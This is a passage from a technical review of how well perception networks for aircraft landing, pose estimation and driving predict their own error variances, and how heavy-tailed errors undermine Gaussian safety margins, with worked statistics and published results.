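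The plot extends only as far as the data. With 1,000 errors, the last point is at a quantile of 3.29, and the few points near it scatter so widely that a designer can learn little from them. Formal normality tests are also weak in the tails. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative probabilities. If the standardised errors are normal except that 4 in 1,000 are huge and all in the dangerous direction, that gap is only 0.004, and the test needs about 115,000 independent errors to distinguish it from chance.

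### The mean squared standardised error

If the predicted variances are right, the squares of the standardised errors average 1:

(1/n) · Σ zᵢ² = 1.

This holds for any error distribution with a finite variance, so the check tests the size of the variances, not the shape of the error distribution. A value of 1.44 means the errors are typically 1.2 times as large as predicted. For independent Gaussian errors, the value has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), or 0.02 for 5,000 errors, and heavier tails increase this. A bias in the errors also raises the value, so the designer should also check that the average of z is close to zero.

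The mean square of the standardised errors is an average over all images, so variances that are too large can cancel variances that are too small. Suppose a network's variances are too large by day and too small at night, so that the standardised errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the half of the images taken by day and 1.32 for the half taken at night. The mean square is (0.25 + 1.75)/2 = 1, the same as if every variance were correct. By day, a margin of 3.09 predicted standard deviations is more than six actual ones and almost never fails. At night, it is only 3.09/1.32 = 2.34 actual ones and fails about once in 100 images. Overall, the margin fails about once in 200 images, five times the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000.

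The table shows what these checks would give, with unlimited data, for this network and four others.

| Standardised errors | Mean square | Share within 1 σ | Share within 1.96 σ | Failures of the 3.09 σ margin per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.00 | 68% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Gaussian, every σ 10% too small | 1.23 | 63% | 92% | 2.7 |
| Gaussian, bias of 0.5 σ towards the limit | 1.25 | 62% | 92% | 4.8 |
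| Half with standard deviation 0.5, half 1.32 | 1.00 | 75% | 93% | 4.9 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom, variance 1 | 1.00 | 77% | 95% | 6.0 |

The biased network and the one with small variances have almost the same values in the first three columns, but the biased one fails nearly twice as often. The Student-t errors have the right mean square and 95% coverage, yet they produce the most failures of the five. Only the share of errors within one standard deviation reveals the problem, as it did in the forest biomass study.

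### Log-likelihood

The average negative log-likelihood on test data is

½ · (mean of z² + mean of log σ² + log 2π).

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, notes that for a given set of predicted variances, testing the mean Gaussian negative log-likelihood is equivalent to testing the mean squared standardised error, because the other terms are then fixed. It is useful for comparing networks on the same data, where it rewards variances that are small on easy images and large on hard ones. It has no fixed target and depends on the units, so changing from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 to it.

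The score also rises much faster when the predicted variance is too small than when it is too large, as Harakeh and Waslander show on the output of an object detector. For Gaussian errors, halving the correct standard deviation raises the score by 0.81, while doubling it raises the score by 0.32. Near the correct value, the score hardly changes. Making every standard deviation 10% too small raises it by only 0.012, although the 1-in-1,000 margin then fails 2.7 times as often as it should.

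### Comparing variances in bins

An average over all images cannot show whether large predicted variances go with large errors. The usual check for this is the expected normalised calibration error, or ENCE. The designer sorts the images by predicted variance, divides them into B bins of equal size, and compares two numbers in each bin: the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average predicted variance, and the root mean squared error (RMSE). Then

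ENCE = (1/B) · Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b.

Suppose the network predicts standard deviations of 0.10 m by day and 0.20 m at night, while the real ones are 0.05 m and 0.26 m. The proportions are roughly those of the day-and-night example, where the mean squared standardised error was 1. With one bin for day and one for night, the relative differences are 0.50 and 0.30, so the ENCE is 0.40 and the miscalibration is obvious.

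Now suppose the network predicts an error standard deviation of 0.10 m for every image, while the real values are 0.05 m by day and 0.13 m at night. Every bin contains the same mixture of day and night images, so the ENCE is close to zero. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) identifies this weakness and proposes a combined score that also accounts for how much the predicted variances differ between images. A designer can get the same information by reporting the spread of the predicted variances next to the ENCE.

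Even with perfect variances, the ENCE depends on the number of bins, B, and the number of errors, n, because chance differences inside each bin count as error. For Gaussian errors, a perfect network scores about 0.56·√(B/n), so with 1,000 errors it would score 0.056 with 10 bins and 0.11 with 40. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) describes this growth with √B and suggests computing the ENCE for several values of B, fitting a straight line against √B, and checking whether the line passes through zero at B = 0. Many studies instead use a fixed number of bins. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which concerns pulse signals from optical sensors, always uses 15 so that its methods can be compared.

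### Checks within groups of inputs

Sorting by predicted variance cannot separate day from night if the network predicts the same variance for both. The designer can group cases by features of the input, such as lighting, weather, distance or the direction of a bend, and repeat the checks in each group. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) explains that the ENCE formula works unchanged with such groups. Torres and colleagues give simulated examples in which about 95% of true values fall inside the 95% intervals overall, but not among cases selected by a feature of the input or of the prediction.

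Grouping errors by location is useful for a vehicle. Suppose a lane network makes the same error each time the car passes a given point, and these fixed errors follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10 m across a route. If the network predicts that standard deviation everywhere, it passes every check on the pooled errors. But at a point where the fixed error is 0.35 m towards the lane marking, the 0.31 m margin fails on every pass. Repeated drives along the route would reveal this, because the standardised errors at that point would all be close to 3.5.

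Checking errors by group is less reliable when the groups are small. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, estimate that binned checks need about 100 samples per bin, though they call this an educated guess. With 20 groups each tested at the 95% level, one will on average fail by chance even if the model is right. The designer can also group errors only by conditions that someone has thought of and recorded.

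### What heavy tails do to these statistics

The result can depend on which check is used. Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 datasets. They applied four methods of correcting the predicted variances to 16 of those datasets, and in nearly every case at least one measure improved while another got worse. They warn that people can therefore pick whichever measure flatters their results. To see which measures to trust, they drew predictions from known Gaussians around the true values, then distorted the means and standard deviations. The ENCE was among the most dependable at detecting the distortion, and they recommend it.

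That test used only Gaussian errors. Pernot studied what happens when errors are not Gaussian, using nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science whose variances had already been calibrated in some way. The study compared the mean squared standardised error with the relative calibration error, (RMV − RMSE)/RMV, calculated over a whole dataset. The relative calibration error has a target of zero and is the quantity that the ENCE averages over bins. For each statistic, Pernot bootstrapped a 95% confidence interval by resampling the data thousands of times, and passed the dataset if the interval contained the statistic's target. The two statistics led to opposite results for five of the nine datasets.

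Pernot used simulations to help explain the disagreement. Each simulated dataset had 5,000 errors with correct predicted variances, so 95% of the datasets should have passed a sound test. In one series, the error for each case was Gaussian, but the predicted variances had a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few very large values. In every setting, 95% of the datasets passed the test of the mean squared standardised error, but fewer than 80% passed the test of the relative calibration error in the most extreme setting.

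The relative calibration error is fragile because it averages squares in the original units, so a few cases with large variances dominate it. One image with a predicted standard deviation of 1 m adds as much to the mean variance as 100 images with 0.10 m. If the error on that image happens to be small, the mean variance and the mean squared error no longer match, even though the predicted variance was correct. In the mean squared standardised error, the same image contributes one small value of z² among many. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation removes differences in scale between images, and the standardised errors usually have lighter tails than the raw ones. When Pernot removed the cases with the largest predicted variances from the real datasets, the relative calibration error changed sharply for several of them, while the mean squared standardised error always stayed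 within its confidence interval.

This advantage disappears when the standardised errors are themselves heavy-tailed. In a second series of simulations, where these errors followed Student-t distributions, both tests became unreliable below about six degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, they passed only about 65% of the correct datasets because the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Real data can produce the opposite error, where a poorly calibrated dataset passes. In one set of 5,905 errors, five outliers raised the mean squared standardised error to about 820 and widened its confidence interval so much that it included the target of 1, so the dataset formally passed.

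Binning by predicted variance makes the variances within most bins similar but does not remove the errors' heavy tails, so Pernot expects the ENCE to be unreliable on such data too. This weakens Wibbeke and colleagues' recommendation for perception networks, at least until someone repeats their controlled test with heavy-tailed errors.

Pernot screens for problem datasets by measuring the skewness of the squared standardised errors, calculated as their mean minus their median, divided by their average distance from the median. This skewness is 0.64 when the standardised errors are normally distributed, and Pernot considers the mean squared standardised error untrustworthy when the skewness is above 0.8. Of 33 further materials datasets, only a little more than half were below 0.8, and only two had values compatible with a normal distribution.

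Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, proposes instead counting how many errors fall within 1.96 predicted standard deviations. For a Student-t distribution with the right variance and more than three degrees of freedom, this share stays within half a percentage point of 95%, so it is a steadier test of whether the variances have the right overall size. Of the 33 datasets, 18 passed, 5 failed and 10 still had tails too heavy to test. But the share is steady because it barely depends on the tails, so passing the test is no evidence that a margin meant to be exceeded only 1 time in 1,000 is correct. In all 33 datasets, more errors fell within one predicted standard deviation than would under a Gaussian.

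### Rescaling the predicted variances

If the variances are wrong by a common factor, the designer can correct them without retraining. The simplest method multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one number, τ, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. Leaving out constants, the average loss is log τ + (mean of z²)/(2τ²). Its derivative is zero when

τ² = mean of z².

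If the mean squared standardised error is 1.44, the designer multiplies every standard deviation by 1.2. The mean square on those data is then 1 by construction, so the final test needs separate runs.

In the day-and-night example the mean of z² is already 1, so τ = 1 and the variances stay wrong. τ is also sensitive to outliers. If 1,000 standardised errors have a mean square of 1 and one more error has z = 30, the mean square rises to 1.9 and τ to 1.38, so a single image widens every margin by 38%. That image may show a real danger or a fault in the reference, and the designer should find out which before rescaling.

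With heavy-tailed errors, getting the variance right can make the coverage worse. When Klushyn and colleagues rescaled the variances of one network that locates human joints, the ENCE fell from 0.154 to 0.081, but the average gap in coverage rose from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. A Gaussian wide enough to match the variance of heavy-tailed errors is too wide for the ordinary ones, so its central intervals contain too many true values.

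More flexible methods also change the shape of the predicted distribution. Torres and colleagues describe a common one, isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from the predicted cumulative probabilities to the observed ones. If only 85% of held-out true values lie below the predicted 90% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 85% one. This corrects coverage on average over all inputs. Their own method makes a separate correction for each new input. It finds the held-out inputs that produce the most similar activity in one of the network's layers, and builds a new distribution from the values of Φ(z) observed for those inputs. Each correction therefore uses a smaller sample, and 100 neighbours provide almost no information about an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. Conformal prediction also uses held-out errors, but sets the bound directly from them instead of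 correcting the predicted distribution.

### How much data the tail needs

The most direct test of a margin is to count how often errors exceed it. With 10,000 independent errors, a correct 1-in-1,000 margin should fail about 10 times. But even if the count is exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For much smaller risks, the designer will usually see no failures and has to work out which failure rates are consistent with that result.

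If each of n independent errors exceeds the margin with probability p, the probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So after n independent trials without a failure, the designer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The table gives the number of trials for several permitted risks, and the driving time if the car collects one independent error per second.

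| Permitted violation probability | Independent errors needed, with no failure | Driving time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 83 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8,300 hours |

These are minimum figures. After a single failure the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the last row becomes 47 million errors. A network is likely to fail the test unless it is much better than the requirement. Even if its true failure rate is a tenth of the permitted rate, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the trials. The figures also apply to each condition separately, so a designer confirming a 1-in-1,000 margin at night in the rain needs 3,000 independent errors from rainy nights.

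Successive video frames share most of their error, so counting each frame as a trial greatly overstates the number of trials. One hour at 40 images a second gives 144,000 frames. If the error stayed within the margin in all of them and the frames were independent, the formula would bound the failure rate at 1 in 48,000. On a real landing approach, however, Valentin and colleagues had to space their measurements one second apart before the correlation between successive errors fell below a third of its maximum. Counting one error per second leaves 3,600 trials and a bound of 1 in 1,200, and even those errors are not fully independent. If the cause of an error lasts for a whole drive, such as a smear on the lens or a camera mounted at a slight angle, the drive is in effect one trial. For the same reason, a designer who bootstraps any of these statistics on video should resample whole runs instead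 of single frames.

With a test set of a few thousand independent errors, a designer can check the 3.09-sigma margin by counting how many exceed it. The 5.20-sigma margin, for a risk of 1 in 10 million, depends on the errors staying Gaussian well beyond the largest one measured.

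## What the measured errors of perception networks look like

How well a Gaussian describes the errors of a perception network depends on the task. Two research groups have found that it fits the errors of networks that locate runway corners, at least when the rarest errors are excluded. When one of these groups applied the same method to networks that locate human joints, a heavier-tailed distribution fitted much better. Studies of three-dimensional object detection measure well how errors grow with distance and vary between objects, but they mostly assume the shape of the error distribution.

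### Runway corners

Valentin and colleagues checked their Gaussian model with a coverage curve for 1,261 validation images, each a 224-by-224-pixel crop containing the whole runway. The curve was close to the diagonal, and they concluded that the model held well. They also described the predictions as slightly overconfident and suggested that a safety-critical system might need predicted standard deviations about 20% larger.

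A 20% correction matters more for a margin than for a coverage curve. If every predicted standard deviation must be increased by 20%, the 90% intervals still contain 83% of the true values. But a margin of 3.09 predicted standard deviations is only 2.58 actual ones, so it fails about once in 200 images instead of once in 1,000, even if the errors are exactly Gaussian. For the 5.20-sigma margin, the failure probability rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 140,000.

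The training loss may explain the overconfidence. The paper's formula adds the full logarithm of the variance to half the squared standardised error, whereas the Gaussian negative log-likelihood adds half the logarithm. Minimising the printed formula would make the standard deviations too small by a factor of √2, so they would need to be increased by 41%. If the formula is a misprint, a more likely cause is that the network learned its variances from training errors, which are smaller than errors on new images.

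Valentin and colleagues also tested the errors jointly, using the statistic behind their monitor. The monitor fits the aircraft's position and orientation, six numbers in total, to the eight coordinates of the four corners, which leaves two independent combinations of the errors. If the errors are Gaussian with the predicted variances, the sum of the squares of these two combinations, after scaling, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The values from the validation images matched this distribution closely. However, the other six combinations change the estimated position and orientation but not the statistic. For example, an error that shifts all four corners sideways together looks almost the same as a small turn of the aircraft.

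The data limit what either check can show. Even with no failures, 1,261 independent images would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 420 on the failure rate. Valentin and colleagues also call for further studies on real-world images.

Klushyn and colleagues had far more data, with over a million real images from cameras on aircraft approaching several airports. The image sequences run from about 6 km before the runway to touchdown and cover day, night, dawn and dusk. They used a twentieth of the images to rescale the predicted variances and a tenth to test the network. After rescaling, the coverage curve for the horizontal and vertical errors together lay close to the diagonal, and the predicted variances agreed well with the measured ones. Coverage was about equally good whether the runway looked small or large in the image, which matters because its apparent size increases greatly during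 an approach.

Only a Gaussian was fitted to the runway data, because the navigation filter requires one. The results support the Gaussian for errors up to about the 99% level, but a heavier-tailed distribution might have fitted even better. A set of 100,000 images could reveal much about rarer errors, depending on how many separate landings the images come from.

### Human joints

The other networks that Klushyn and colleagues tested locate joints and facial points of people in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They froze four trained networks, a small and a large one from each of the YOLO-NAS and YOLO26 families, and added outputs that predict the variances of the horizontal and vertical errors and the correlation between them. They fitted two alternative corrections on a fifth of the validation images and kept the rest for testing. One correction rescales the Gaussian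 for each type of joint. The other replaces it with a Student-t distribution, which has one more adjustable number per joint for the weight of the tails.

The table gives results for three of the networks. The coverage gap is the average difference between nominal and observed coverage, and ENCE is the binned comparison of predicted and measured variances. Lower values are better for both.

| Network | Error model | Average coverage gap | ENCE |
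|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-NAS, large | Gaussian, as trained | 0.0252 | 0.154 |
| | Gaussian, rescaled | 0.0602 | 0.081 |
| | Student-t | 0.0020 | 0.077 |
| YOLO26, small | Gaussian, as trained | 0.0473 | 0.053 |
| | Gaussian, rescaled | 0.0554 | 0.043 |
| | Student-t | 0.0055 | 0.030 |
| YOLO26, large | Gaussian, as trained | 0.0537 | 0.071 |
| | Gaussian, rescaled | 0.0658 | 0.061 |
| | Student-t | 0.0037 | 0.074 |

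The small YOLO-NAS network behaved the same way, with a coverage gap of 0.058 for the rescaled Gaussian and 0.002 for the Student-t. The Student-t's extra parameter cannot explain such a large improvement, because the test images were not used in the fitting. However, for the large YOLO26 network, the Student-t's variances matched the measured ones slightly less well than the rescaled Gaussian's did.

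For all three networks in the table, rescaling the Gaussian improved the variances but made the coverage worse. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the two-dimensional errors follow a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom, and the network's predicted standard deviations are c times the correct ones. The region that a Gaussian model expects to contain a share p of the true positions then contains a share

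1 − (1 − ½·c²·ln(1 − p))⁻³.

An ENCE of 0.154 means that errors in a typical bin differ from the predicted size by about 15%. If the errors are larger than predicted in every bin, the predicted standard deviations are about 13% too small, so c = 0.87. Perfect rescaling brings c to 1.

| Nominal coverage | Observed, standard deviations 13% too small | Observed, correct standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
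| 50% | 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| 99.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| Average gap | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The average gaps are close to the measured 0.025 and 0.060, although six degrees of freedom is only an illustrative choice. A Gaussian is too wide in the middle of a heavy-tailed distribution. Before rescaling, the standard deviations were too small, which happened to offset this excess width. Rescaling corrected the standard deviations, so the excess width was no longer offset.

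The rescaled Gaussian is still the better of the two for setting a safety margin. In this example, it halves the share of true positions outside the 99.9% region, from 22 to 11 in 1,000, though the share should be 1 in 1,000 if the errors were Gaussian as modeled. The unrescaled Gaussian has the smaller average coverage gap, so a designer who chose by that measure would pick the model whose region misses the true position more often.

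The misfit also occurs at keypoints with smaller predicted uncertainty. When Klushyn and colleagues removed the 16–17% of keypoints with the largest predicted uncertainty relative to the size of the person, the coverage gap of the rescaled Gaussian fell only from 0.058 to 0.054 for the small YOLO-NAS network and did not improve for the large one.

Matching has removed some large errors from these figures, but fewer than it would if each joint were matched separately. The matching rule averages over all of a person's joints, so a detection with most joints in the right place counts as a match even if one ankle is far off.

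### Where the heavy tails come from

One cause is the loss that trained the networks to locate the joints. Let u be the distance between the predicted and true position of a joint, divided by a tolerance that depends on the size of the person and the type of joint. Leaving aside the average over joints, the loss is

L = 1 − exp(−u²/2),

and its gradient with respect to u is u·exp(−u²/2). The gradient is largest at u = 1, where it is 0.61. At u = 3 it has fallen to 0.03, and at u = 5 to 0.00002. A joint five tolerances from its true position therefore has about 30,000 times less influence on training than a joint one tolerance away. With a squared-error loss it would have five times more. Training reduces the small errors and leaves the very large ones almost untouched.

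Designers use losses that level off for large errors because such losses make the network robust to wrong labels. Klushyn and colleagues tried to make the errors of the small YOLO-NAS network more Gaussian by training it further with a modified loss, which averages the squared errors of several people before applying the exponential. The middle of the error distribution then fitted a Gaussian much better, but the tails remained heavy. The network's average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell from 0.593 to 0.585. Because the modified loss also levels off for large errors, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the remaining tail comes from the loss and how much from the images.

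Some large errors arise because the images lead the network to confuse left and right. Klushyn and colleagues show examples in which the network assigned knees and ankles to the wrong leg, and YOLO-NAS's predicted variances were particularly poor for these joints. Suppose a network locates an ankle with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, but in 2% of similar images it marks the other ankle, 40 pixels away. The root mean squared error is then about 7.5 pixels, and a network with well-calibrated variances would predict a standard deviation of about that size. About 85% of the errors fall within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian. A 40-pixel error is 5.3 predicted standard deviations. A Gaussian would produce an error that large about once in 9 million images, whereas in this example it occurs about once in 50.

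Occlusion can produce heavy tails without any such mix-up. When a table hides someone's feet, the network has to infer where the feet are from the rest of the body. The inference may be accurate for a person standing upright and poor for a person with crossed legs, and the visible part of the image may not show which case applies. The errors could be Gaussian in each case but with different variances, while the network predicts the same variance for both. A Student-t distribution is a mixture of this kind, in which the errors are Gaussian and the inverse of their variance follows a gamma distribution.

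A better variance output can remove heavy tails caused by differences visible in the image, but not those caused by factors the table doesn't show.

Comparison with the runway system suggests that the images matter more than the loss. Klushyn and colleagues built that system on the small YOLO-NAS network, whose standard loss is the one above, and a Gaussian still fitted its errors fairly well. They attribute this to the simpler scene, because a runway has a fixed shape, its appearance varies little and its corners are rarely hidden. A loss that ignores large errors probably does less harm when few images are ambiguous enough to cause such errors.

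### Does the central limit theorem justify a Gaussian?

Valentin and colleagues name four sources of error: camera noise, the division of the image into pixels, changes in lighting, and the network's approximation error. They argue that the combined effect of such independent sources tends towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The theorem usually concerns a sum of many independent terms with finite variances, each contributing a negligible share of the total variance. As the number of terms grows, the distribution of the standardized sum approaches the standard normal.

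The central limit theorem applies only if the errors add up. For small disturbances they roughly do, because slightly more pixel noise moves the estimated corner slightly further. But when a network mistakes one edge for another, the estimated corner jumps by an amount that depends on where the other edge is.

The sources of error also have to be independent. Lighting makes this doubtful, because a dark image has more camera noise relative to its signal and probably a larger approximation error. When a shared condition such as darkness increases several errors at once, their sum follows a mixture of narrow and wide distributions, and adding more such errors does not remove the heavy tails. A network can correct for this only to the extent that its predicted variance changes with the condition.

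The requirement that no single source of error dominates fails in Valentin and colleagues' results. They describe misplacing the far end of the runway, which caused the 184 m error, as a common failure mode, and in such images that mistake accounts for nearly the whole error. The theorem could still justify a Gaussian for the remaining images, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume a Gaussian only for those.

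Even when every condition holds, the approximation is much worse in the tails than in the middle. The table compares a Gaussian with two sums of ten independent errors of equal variance. The errors are uniform in one sum, so each has a fixed maximum size, and Laplace in the other, with a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. All three distributions have the same overall variance.

| Error distribution | Above 1.645 σ | Above 3.09 σ | Above 5.20 σ |
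|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5.0% | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Sum of ten uniform errors | 5.0% | 0.65 in 1,000 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| Sum of ten Laplace errors | 5.0% | 1.8 in 1,000 | 39 in 10 million |

At the 5% level, the Gaussian, the sum of Laplace errors and the sum of uniform errors are indistinguishable. The sum of Laplace errors exceeds 5.20 standard deviations 39 times as often as a Gaussian error does, while the sum of uniform errors almost never exceeds it. The central limit theorem gives a good reason to expect roughly Gaussian errors in clear images, and a coverage curve can confirm it, but neither is evidence about a risk of 1 in 10 million.

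### From pixels to positions

A controller usually needs a position in metres, and errors that are Gaussian in the image are not necessarily Gaussian in space. Klushyn and colleagues used their runway corners and the predicted variances to calculate the aircraft's three-dimensional position and its covariance. The position covariances were less well calibrated than those in the image.

Klushyn and colleagues blame two simplifications in their conversion. It treats the camera's lens and mounting as exactly known, so the covariance omits any error in them. It also approximates the projection as linear around the estimated position, which becomes inaccurate at long range, where the runway covers few pixels.

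A simplified case shows the effect of the approximation. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the network measures the apparent width of a runway 45 m wide. The distance in metres is then

distance = 2,000 × 45 / width in pixels.

A measured width of 15 pixels gives a distance of 6,000 m. If the width error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the straight-line approximation gives a Gaussian distance error with a standard deviation of 400 m, so errors of three standard deviations lie 1,200 m to either side of the estimate. But a true width of 12 pixels corresponds to 7,500 m and one of 18 pixels to 5,000 m, so with the same pixel errors the true distance is 1,500 m beyond the estimate or 1,000 m short of it.

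The true distance exceeds the upper 1-in-1,000 limit about once in 190 images, but falls below the lower one only about once in 20,000. The pixel errors in this example are perfectly Gaussian, so checking them in the image would not reveal this problem. A designer should therefore repeat the checks on the quantity the controller uses.

The distance error also grows quickly with range. At 3,000 m the runway is 30 pixels wide, and an error of 1 pixel shifts the distance estimate by about 100 m. Halving the distance cuts the error to a quarter if the pixel error stays the same.

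### Three-dimensional object detection

The same geometry applies when cars use cameras to locate other road users. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) reports that camera-based detectors tend to make their largest position errors along the line of sight, because an image gives only indirect information about depth. It assumes that the standard deviation of this depth error grows in proportion to distance, while the sideways error stays constant. The depth error grows more slowly than in the runway example because the paper also assumes that pixel errors shrink as objects get smaller in the image.

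On 80 driving sequences from Waymo's public dataset, a camera-based detector called BEVFormer had an average precision of 50.7% for vehicles under the usual scoring rule, which requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap. Allowing depth errors of up to 10% of the distance raised this to 82.9%, which means many of the detector's apparent failures were real detections at the wrong depth. For a detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the same allowance raised the score only from 89.0% to 89.7%.

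For the matched vehicles, the paper also gives a score that falls from 1 for a perfect depth estimate to 0 for an error at the 10% limit. BEVFormer's scores imply an average depth error of about 1.6% of the distance within 30 m, 1.5% between 30 and 50 m, and 2.2% beyond that. The error therefore grows roughly in proportion to distance, from about 0.3 m at 20 m to 1.3 m at 60 m. A single fixed variance would be far too large for near vehicles or far too small for distant ones. But the calculation leaves out errors above 10% of the distance, and the shape of the distribution can't be determined from an average.

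Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) compared several error models in *EMPERROR*. To test driving software with realistic perception errors, they trained models to imitate the output of three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded drives. The simplest model added noise from one fixed Gaussian per type of object, much like the measurement noise in a standard Kalman filter. Others used a network to predict a Gaussian or Student-t distribution for each object from its true position, motion and visibility. Their own model, also called EMPERROR, processes all the objects in a scene together and can output objects that are not there.

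The table shows how much each model's average errors differed from those of one detector, DETR3D, over a range of detection rates. A value of zero would mean a perfect match.

| Error model | Position | Orientation | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian for each type of object | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Gaussian that depends on the object | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.274 |
| Student-t that depends on the object | 0.117 | 0.072 | 0.333 |
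| EMPERROR | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

Letting the error depend on the object produced most of the improvement, cutting the position mismatch by more than two thirds. Switching to a Student-t reduced that mismatch a little further but made the results in the other two columns slightly worse. The comparison is good evidence against a fixed variance, but it is weak evidence about tails because it uses average errors.

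EMPERROR's advantage over the models that treat each object separately suggests a weakness in another common assumption, that errors are independent. Hanselmann and colleagues note that camera-based detectors often report one vehicle several times, at different depths along the same line of sight. They also show a group of parked cars whose orientation errors depend on their surroundings. A model that draws each error separately failed to reproduce this pattern.

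Such patterns can be dangerous even when no single error is unusual. Hanselmann and colleagues searched EMPERROR's plausible outputs for errors that would make a learned planner choose a path leading to a collision. When EMPERROR imitated BEVFormer, the planner's collision rate was 3.4% with the most likely errors and 6.2% with those found by the search. In a comparison based on DETR3D, the errors that caused collisions were typically no larger than the detector's real ones. A margin computed for each object from the size of its own error does not account for harmful combinations of errors.

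Some detectors use a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Better Performance and More Explainable Uncertainty for 3D Object Detection*, trained a lidar-based detector to predict a Laplace distribution for each coordinate of the eight corners of a vehicle's box. For one coordinate with error e and predicted scale b, the loss is

ln(2b) + |e|/b.

The Laplace loss grows with the absolute error instead of its square, so wrong labels disturb training less than they do with a Gaussian loss. A Laplace distribution with scale b has variance 2b², and its one-sided 1-in-1,000 point lies 4.39 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.09 for a Gaussian.

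On KITTI, a public driving dataset, adding predicted uncertainty to a simple version of the detector raised its average precision from 66.0% to 77.5% on objects of moderate difficulty. That is a good reason to train with this loss, but it does not show that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which Pan and colleagues assumed. They also treated the 24 corner coordinates as independent, which cannot be true because seven numbers determine the whole box.

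Their predicted variances follow a sensible pattern. Beyond 10 m, they grow with distance, and corners near many laser points have smaller variances than corners near few. Within 10 m, they grow as the vehicle gets closer, because the sensor captures only part of it. A designer who assumed that errors always grow with distance would set too small a margin for the nearest vehicles, where there is the least room for error.

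Some new driving systems still assume Gaussian errors. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood and enlarges each obstacle by a quantile of its predicted position error. It gives each box coordinate its own variance and assumes no correlation between coordinates. That assumption fits poorly when errors are largest along the line of sight. For a vehicle seen at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes, with a standard deviation of 1 m in depth and 0.2 m sideways, the error along each axis has a standard deviation of 0.72 m, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.92.

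Without the correlation, the model has a standard deviation of 0.72 m in every direction, which is 28% too small along the line of sight and more than three times too large across it. Chen and colleagues enlarge obstacles equally along both axes, so the corners of the enlarged box still cover the larger depth errors. A Kalman filter that used the same variances directly would give the depth estimate about twice the weight it should have.

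## How controllers and monitors turn a predicted variance into a safety margin

Before a predicted variance affects the steering, software converts it from pixels to metres. A Kalman filter then combines the new estimate with earlier ones, and a controller or monitor multiplies the resulting standard deviation by a Gaussian quantile. The conversion and the filter can give the correct variance whatever the distribution of the errors, but the quantile gives the correct probability only if the errors are Gaussian.

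### From pixels to metres

A car with two cameras can measure distance from disparity, the difference between an object's horizontal positions in the left and right images. Suppose that, for one pair of cameras,

distance in metres = 100 / disparity in pixels,

and a network estimates a disparity of 10 pixels with a predicted standard deviation of 1 pixel. The estimated distance is 10 m.

The usual way to find the uncertainty of the distance is to multiply the pixel standard deviation by the slope of the conversion at the estimate. The slope here is −100/10² = −1 m per pixel, so the standard deviation of the distance is 1 m. This step does not assume Gaussian errors. If the conversion were a straight line, it would give the correct result for any error distribution with a finite variance. But the conversion is a curve, as in the runway-width example, so a symmetric error in disparity becomes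 a skewed error in distance:

| True disparity | True distance | Distance by the straight-line method |
|---|---|---|
| 13.09 pixels | 7.6 m | 6.9 m |
| 11 pixels | 9.1 m | 9.0 m |
| 10 pixels | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 9 pixels | 11.1 m | 11.0 m |
| 6.91 pixels | 14.5 m | 13.1 m |

If errors in disparity are Gaussian, the true distance exceeds the upper 1-in-1,000 limit of 13.1 m about once in 110 cases and falls below the lower limit of 6.9 m about once in 260,000. A car approaching an obstacle is in danger if the true distance is shorter than estimated, so the straight-line margin is too cautious. An aircraft that must not land short of the runway is in danger if the true distance is longer than estimated, so the margin is too small.

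In this example the designer can avoid the problem by calculating the limits in pixels and converting them to distances. Distance always falls as disparity rises, so the 1-in-1,000 limits in disparity convert exactly into 1-in-1,000 limits in distance, 7.6 m and 14.5 m. This does not work for a position that depends on many pixel coordinates, but the designer can instead simulate many sets of pixel errors and recalculate the position for each.

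To locate an aircraft from runway corners, Klushyn and colleagues use the straight-line method in several dimensions. Let the matrix J contain the change in each pixel coordinate per metre of aircraft movement in each direction, and let Σ_y be the covariance of the pixel errors. The covariance of the position is then approximately

(Jᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ J)⁻¹.

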